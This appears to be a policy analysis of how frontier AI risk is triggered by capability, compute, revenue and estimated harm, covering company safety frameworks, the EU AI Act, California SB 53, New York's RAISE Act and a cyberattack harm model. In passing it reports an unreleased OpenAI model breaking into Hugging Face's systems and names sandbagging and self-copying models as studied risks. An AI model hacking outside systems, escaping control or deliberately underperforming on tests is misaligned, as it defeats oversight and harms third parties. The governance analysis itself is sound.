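Anthropic's upper biological threshold also concerns new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Unlike an ordinary if-then commitment, the policy contains two sets of safeguards for this threshold. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting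 attacks with such weapons. Its recommendation for the whole industry is much stricter, and would probably require security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

Anthropic will not promise to meet the stricter standard on its own, for competitive reasons. Drawing this distinction is more candid than making a promise the company expected to break, but Anthropic is no longer committed to doing what it thinks safety requires when a model reaches the threshold.

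### From company policies to law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, and most of those that published a framework chose capability.

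By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contained.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
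| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

In METR's count, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements. The gaps at other companies matter because the elements depend on one another. xAI had capability thresholds, but METR found no commitment in its framework to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and a weak test can make a dangerous model appear to fall below a threshold. NVIDIA had conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds. METR's count used an older version of Anthropic's policy. The current version commits the company to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, although Anthropic says it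 may pause in others.

A count of this kind shows whether companies have addressed a subject, but not how well. Also in December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and most did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. This is compatible with METR's finding that eight frameworks had conditions for halting development, because a company can promise to stop if its safeguards are inadequate without specifying when that would be. The percentages depend on how the researchers chose and weighted their criteria, so they are more useful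 for finding gaps than for estimating how safe a company is.

Legislators have since drawn on the companies' frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for frontier AI laws in California and New York. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to model capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can currently do.

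California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law lets the developer choose those thresholds. Binding promises are an improvement on voluntary ones, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

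### The objection that thresholds are vague and arbitrary

Many key words in these frameworks are vague. From the trial by Hong and colleagues, one honest evaluator could conclude that the chatbots gave novices significant help with the individual steps, and another that they enabled nobody to do anything.

The companies reply that precise rules become outdated. Anthropic's first policy specified some of its tests in advance and required a safety margin, meaning the tests had to give warning before a sixfold increase in effective computing power could carry a model to the next level. The company dropped both requirements in 2024 after finding that its best tests changed too often to fix in advance and that the science of evaluation could not support a confident prediction about the margin. It has also stopped listing the exact safeguards future models will need, because it found such lists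 too rigid. It says developers should instead make a strong argument that their system is safe. The chapter on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form, with eight main claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

This is a fair defense of changing the tests, but it gives too little weight to how precise rules make lapses detectable. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, so in 2024 the company could report that it had finished one round three days late. It also reported that its tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold margin. Nobody could have found a comparable lapse if the company had only promised to make a strong argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A better compromise would be to let companies replace a test or a number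 when it becomes outdated, but require them to always have a specific one in force.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also reaches the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because AI is doing the research. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9. Because the gains multiply, two normal years produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress is twice as fast if developers achieve a gain of about 81, rather than 18, in one year.

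Anthropic took several attempts to define this threshold. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In a November filing for its planned share sale, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say in the filing which models those are or how much acceleration it expects from them.

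It seems more likely that Anthropic revised the threshold because the concept was hard to define than because it wanted to escape its duties. The company logged each change publicly, and four months after the July revision it announced that it had crossed the threshold. A critic could still say that Anthropic kept changing the threshold as it approached, and the July change did rule out one way of crossing it. A company with worse intentions could make the same kind of revision.

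The complaint that companies choose their thresholds without justification is partly right. Companies have a good reason to draw a line at helping novices, because there are so many of them. Suppose that 10,000 people have the specialist skill to make a certain pathogen, 50 million have a basic technical education, and one person in 10 million in either group would use the pathogen to kill if they could. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.001 among the specialists. If a model gave everyone with a basic technical education the same ability, the expected number would rise by about five. But this does not show how much help is too much, or how strong the safeguards should be. To decide that, a company would need to estimate how much harm each level of help would cause, and most frameworks contain no such estimate.

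Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, measurable dangers that the company has already identified. It would miss a harm that builds up slowly or that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI's answer is a second list of categories that it studies but has not yet set thresholds for. These include models that copy themselves and models that deliberately underperform on tests. This is a reasonable research plan, since a threshold that nobody can measure cannot trigger anything, but it offers little protection until thresholds are set.

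Events in 2026 gave this criticism some support. After one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework. OpenAI had already listed hacking as a danger, but it had underestimated the risk of a model causing harm before release.

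Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI reduced its four levels to two in 2025. The Low and Medium levels triggered no important duties, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that they helped people think about how close a model was to being dangerous. A more serious gap is that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model became Critical, according to a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A commitment to act when a model reaches a certain level is worth little if it does not specify the action. No company can list every safeguard for a model it has not built, but it could describe those for the next level up and revise them as it learns more. Anthropic had committed to defining the tests for each level before its models reached the level below, but it abandoned that commitment in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities do not come in neatly grouped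 levels.

The companies also judge their own compliance. Anthropic has done the most to address this. If a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public risk report omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see an almost complete version and publish a critique. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. However, the reviewer cannot block a release, and the auditors Anthropic commissions each year check whether it followed its procedures, not whether it made the right decision. Anthropic believes that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

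## Duties triggered by computing power or company size

A capability threshold can only apply to a model that someone has tested, so a law needs another way to decide which developers must run the tests. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute, and the three states reserve their strictest duties for developers with large revenues. Compute and revenue serve as proxies for danger because they tend to accompany it and are easier to measure.

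### Why legislators count computing power

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defense of compute thresholds. It starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises. Lower error usually means greater ability, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. People also rely on it more, so its failures do more harm.

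A developer can estimate training compute in advance, because it depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) would need about 5,300 chips for ten weeks, and a run of 10²⁶ would need about 53,000 for the same period. Birch would therefore know, when it rents the chips, which thresholds its next model will cross, months before it could test the model's knowledge of biology.

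Outsiders can also check the compute figure. A company that rents out chips knows how long a customer used them, even if it never sees the customer's data or designs. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts students and small start-ups.

Using less compute to stay below the threshold will also normally leave Birch with a weaker model, which is roughly what the legislators wanted. Triggers based on dangerous properties can have a worse effect because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, they would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties.

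The case for the particular numbers is weaker, and Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for them. President Biden's executive order on AI introduced the figure of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters of California's first frontier AI bill saw 10²⁶ as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. The figure is a sensible way to pick out models that nobody has experience with, though this is not evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

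### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes some duties on every company that provides a general-purpose model in Europe. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Under the text of the Act, reproduced by Prighter, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is evidence of it. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

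The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in either direction. A provider can contest it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. These corrections make the European trigger the best designed of those now in law, provided the Commission learns about dangerous small models in time.

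These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. On August 2, 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, impose fines and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

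The AI Office has few people for this work. Its unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

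The threshold has not changed since legislators agreed on it in 2023, though the Commission can amend it without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities in February. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

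### The American state laws

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages if they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less.

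Newsom signed one of those bills, Senate Bill 53, on September 29, 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a second threshold of $500 million in revenue. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

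A developer above both thresholds must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. In its transparency reports, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how third parties were involved, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). "Catastrophic" means mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The developer must also assess models that it uses only internally, and it normally sends those assessments to the state every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This partly fills the gap that Kwon and Casper identified, although the state still depends on what the company chooses to assess.

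Amendments made the bill milder in the legislature. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the summaries of internal risk assessments confidential, and protected false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader trigger. It covered distilled models and set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs. Maldonado reports that the legislature replaced both provisions with California's language in March 2026. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess them. Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315. That bill and a draft federal bill use the same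 definition of a frontier model. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties also require $500 million in revenue | California's definitions, since March 2026 |
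| Main duties | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Publish transparency reports; report critical incidents; if large, publish and follow a safety framework | Publish safety protocols; report incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
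| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

The European duties go further than the American ones. A developer in Europe has to reduce the risks it finds, whereas California mostly requires it to disclose what it is doing about them and then do what it said. The penalties differ even more. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion in Europe but at most $1 million per violation in California, the same maximum as for a company a hundredth of its size. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists failures to publish, to report and to comply with the framework among the violations. For the largest developers, bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than California's fine.

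### What changes as one developer grows

Suppose Birch sells its chatbot in Europe and the United States. It trains a bigger model each time, and its revenue rises later.

| Birch's position | New duties |
|---|---|
| Trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Europe: document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarize the training content |
| Trains one with 2 × 10²⁵ | Europe: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
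| Trains one with 2 × 10²⁶, with revenue of $100 million | California: publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents |
| Keeps the same model, but revenue reaches $600 million | California: publish and follow a safety framework, add risk assessments to its reports, report regularly on internal use |

Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a leading developer would take around 20 months to go from the European threshold to the Californian one.

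In the last row, Birch's duties grow although its model is no more dangerous than before. More revenue usually means more users, and a richer company can more easily pay people to write reports, so the extra paperwork has some justification. The light treatment in the row above is harder to justify, because with $100 million in revenue, Birch could own the most powerful model in the world and California would not require it to have a safety framework.

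The table also doesn't show when Birch's chatbot first became able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the first model could already do this, no state's frontier law would have applied to it. The conglomerate Alder, by contrast, might train so inefficiently that it spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a mediocre chatbot. Because Alder's revenue is large, all the California duties on the list would apply to it at once. In Europe, it could at least argue that its model is too weak to count.

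### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should stop using the properties of models to trigger duties. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer's duties would extend to its activities as a whole.

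They compare this with how American law treats banks and drugs. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure elsewhere in a bank can make its products risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole institution. AI developers look more like banks, since a company may change its model every few weeks and the model's safety depends on continuous monitoring.

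A rule about individual models would not cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method that lets a hostile government build powerful models. A malicious employee might sabotage the systems that watch for misuse. Dozens of small models, each far below the compute threshold, might together do what none of them could do alone.

A company-wide rule also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one invites arguments about which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it finds in any of its systems, including those still in training. This is the strongest part of their proposal, and it would work particularly well for models the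 company never releases.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company could split its research spending among subsidiaries so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and there are so few frontier developers that this would be easy to spot. The second is that smaller companies may become dangerous as AI abilities spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but they argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules because new risks would appear there first.

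Another reply is that spending is also a proxy, and a less direct one than compute. Alder could spend $1 billion on research and get a mediocre chatbot, while Birch got a dangerous one for $200 million. Bommasani and colleagues warned, citing DeepSeek, that small organizations can have influential models. That warning applies to spending as well as to head count, though less strongly, because spending on AI research is at least related to AI.

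A spending trigger has one clear advantage over the revenue threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. It would fully cover a young company, which can spend $2 billion of its investors' money on training before it has sold anything. Under the California law, that company would have only the lighter set of duties, probably when it has the fewest safety staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the choice of trigger is separate from the content of the duties. As a possible intermediate step, they suggest that a law could impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, perhaps with a spending requirement as well. Senate Bill 53, which California enacted less than three months after they published, comes close to this. The combination seems better than either trigger alone, because the compute threshold excludes companies that spend heavily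 on unrelated kinds of AI, and the company-wide duties cover risks that no single model creates. Replacing the bill's revenue test with a spending test would improve it further.

### Where compute stops tracking danger

In the well-known paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued against these laws. She questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Later developments have supported much of her criticism.

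The simplest problem is that training methods improve. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that this number falls by a factor of three each year. An equally dangerous model would then take 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2027, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029. It would fall below California's threshold from 2027 and below the threshold for Europe's presumption from 2029. Over the same years, cheaper chips would bring more and more harmless models above both thresholds.

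Developers also improve models after pretraining, the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could therefore perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶. In 2024 they nevertheless recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later stages usually used around 1 percent as much. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later stages used 10 to 20 percent of the total.

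The method of counting compute can now determine whether a law applies. If Birch uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for everything after it, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. Birch is below the European threshold if only pretraining counts, but above it on the cumulative count that the AI Act suggests. The cumulative count is better now that later training matters so much, but it is unclear what it should include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or the compute it used on a failed run that it had to repeat. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the total might keep growing indefinitely.

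Some of a model's ability now comes from computation done outside training. In September 2024, shortly before Newsom's veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has longer to think. A small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have been below the threshold in Senate Bill 1047. The same model can be weak or strong depending on how much a user is willing to pay for each answer, and no measure of training compute can capture that difference.

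Distillation is the most direct way around a threshold, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability with a small fraction of the compute. New York's text originally covered distillation but no longer does. The large model's developer would still have company-wide duties, but an unrelated party that distilled the model could have no duties under any of the state laws.

Finally, a regulator may be unable to enforce its rules against a foreign developer. The EU applies its rules to foreign companies that offer AI on the European market, and a fine or ban is a serious threat to those that sell there. It threatens a foreign developer much less if the developer has no European customers and publishes its weights for free. A regulator could order the developer to stop, but people would already have copies of the weights.

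### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They reply that Hooker's objection is based on a misunderstanding of the threshold's purpose. They would use it to decide which developers have to notify the government and test their models. The test results, rather than the amount of compute, would then generally determine which safeguards are necessary. A government could require some safeguards as a precaution before the results come in, but should lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

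Doctors use screening tests in the same way, giving many people a cheap test and those who test positive an expensive one. Under a law of this kind, Alder would have to file a notification and do some testing for its wasteful training run, but little else. The defense is therefore convincing against the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, as long as the first duties are light. Senate Bill 53 mostly meets that condition. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 met it less well, because it attached a legal duty of care to the same threshold.

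This defense of thresholds is much weaker when a threshold misses a dangerous model, because nobody sends that model for further tests. The obvious remedy is a power like Europe's to designate models below the threshold. California's law includes no such power and requires only an annual reassessment of its definitions.

It is unclear whether a government should raise or lower the compute threshold over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models of a certain size are harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would cheaper chips that bring small companies within the law's scope. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct a federal agency to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That definition would track danger more closely, but using it as the only trigger would bring back the original problem that someone has to test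 a model before anyone knows whether the law applies. It would be better to keep a compute threshold that applies automatically and let the government add any other model that shows a dangerous ability.

Thresholds can also be defended on the assumption that they will eventually fail. The developers with the most compute will usually be the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability, and others will catch up as the cost falls. In the example where the cost falls threefold each year, the first dangerous model appears about three years before one that is not covered by the European presumption. If the leading developer has to report what it finds, the government can use those years to prepare vaccines, or to make power grids and hospitals harder to attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend a massive investment of this kind if dangerous abilities are about to spread.

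This is a good argument for putting the heaviest duties on the leaders, but it holds only if the abilities spread slowly and the government uses the delay. Stealing the leader's weights eliminates the delay, and distillation shortens it. Of the duties that a compute threshold triggers, protecting the weights therefore matters most to this argument.

### California's first year

The first serious test of Senate Bill 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The problem lay in what the duty covered, not in the use of compute and revenue as triggers, since OpenAI was the kind of company the legislators had in mind. The Assembly's analysis notes that amendments had narrowed some categories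 of critical incident to those that actually result in harm, which may be why the break-in did not count. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one had been a mistake.

高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only days after the break-in.

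A definition that requires harm is poorly suited to a law meant to provide early warning. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare and too destructive to be the only source of lessons. The same reasoning applies to a model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents Senate Bill 53 as a response to a dilemma. A government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions, makes them publish the evidence and lets public bodies check it. On this view, the law should mainly produce information in its first years. The report describes the law as a critical first step, but argues that California also needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reporting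 of serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. It also discusses the question of which companies the law should cover.

The American Enterprise Institute reached a similar judgment in October, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That explains why a legislature might begin with disclosure. But disclosure is justified only by what it reveals, and the reporting duty did not apply to the best-known incident of the year.

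In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On November 18, Newsom published recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

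These proposals would change the content of the duties more than their triggers. Companies currently write the frameworks they have to follow, and state standards would address that weakness. But if "all AI companies" includes those far below 10²⁶ operations, a start-up with a harmless product could face independent tests at every stage, and the state's few experts would have less time for the most powerful models. The recommendations would work better with a light standard for everyone and the full program of tests only for developers above a threshold.

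California has begun to create the profession of independent tester that such a program would need. Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on two recent laws. One sets up a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI models, and the other sets up a public register of AI auditors. States could also share what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York send confidential safety reports securely to other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. For a small state with no frontier developers and no AI specialists, that may be the only practical way to find out what the largest companies have told their regulators.

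## Duties triggered by expected harm or by use

Like computing power and revenue, capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on who can use a model, what they use it for and how well other people can defend themselves. For this reason, some critics of capability thresholds want regulators to estimate the harm and limit it directly, while others want regulators to focus less on models and more on the organizations that use them.

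### Setting a limit on risk

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a developer may not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

Other dangerous industries already have numerical risk limits. In American aviation, the limit for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 planes each flying 3,000 hours a year would average one such failure about every 333 years. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator normally has to reduce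 the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the Hand formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

AI regulators could not simply copy a risk limit from other industries, because the limits vary by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest accepted probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

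Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern what the public cares about. Risk thresholds also let a company compare safety spending across different risks. Suppose Birch spends $10 million on filters against hacking, which prevent 5 expected deaths a year, when the same sum spent on biology filters would prevent 50. Birch would miss this mistake if it used a separate capability threshold for each risk, but would see it with a common limit on expected deaths. A company that commits to a limit in advance also cannot decide after a worrying test that the risk is acceptable.

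It can, however, produce a lower estimate, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong because there are few past incidents. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about the attackers, so neither has all the information. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

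Because the estimates are so unreliable, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows Birch's chatbot to cause at most 0.05 extra poisonings a year, and 100 of its users want to poison someone. The chance that the chatbot enables each user to succeed can be at most 1 in 2,000. If filters stop 90 percent of these attempts, the limit rises to 1 in 200. Birch's evaluators would look for the test score that corresponds to each limit, and those scores would become the capability thresholds without and with filters.

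Experts seem to like risk thresholds as one consideration among several. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model scored 1.22. Using them to set capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues prefer, scored 0.56, and a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold scored 0. The experts worried about the lack of reliable estimates (1.23) and even more about companies downplaying risks (1.44).

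### A calculation for hacking

In July 2026 Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to make such an estimate. Their formula for the harm that a model adds in a year is

added harm = release factor × [(attempts × chance of success × harm per success) with AI − the same product without AI]

They calculate this for ten kinds of cyberattack and add up the results. The release factor adjusts for how easily people can access the model. It equals 1 for a service open to the public.

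Anterola and colleagues use the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 out of 10 attempts. They assume that large firms face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year without AI, and that a public model adds 10 percent, or 5,000 attempts. Applying the test's 60 percent success rate to these added attempts gives 3,000 successful attacks at $4 million each, or $12 billion. The calculation leaves existing attacks unchanged, so they cancel out in the subtraction.

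| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
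| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of highly skilled attack | 3,272 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

The added harm depends heavily on the release factor. A model with open weights gets a factor of 2, because users can remove the safeguards. If only vetted customers can use the model, the factor is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who rarely pass identity checks, and 0.09 for the most skilled attackers, such as governments that can pose as ordinary customers. The next table shows the added harm for three estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year without AI.

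| Who can use the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
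| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion a year, a number they take from California's definition of a catastrophe. In the central case, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5 percent of the exposure from public access to bring the total below $1 billion. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident and theirs combine millions of small frauds.

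Only two of the main inputs come from outside evidence. Other researchers estimated the $500 billion cost of cybercrime (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and the 60 percent comes from the test. Anterola and colleagues chose the number of existing attempts, the success rates and the losses so that the ten kinds of attack would add up to $500 billion, and they guessed the number of extra attempts and the release factors. Even the 60 percent is uncertain, because a test network is not a real company. When they multiplied estimates for each stage of an attack on a large firm, they got a success rate of 8.4 percent, which would cut the harm from the two attacks on large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

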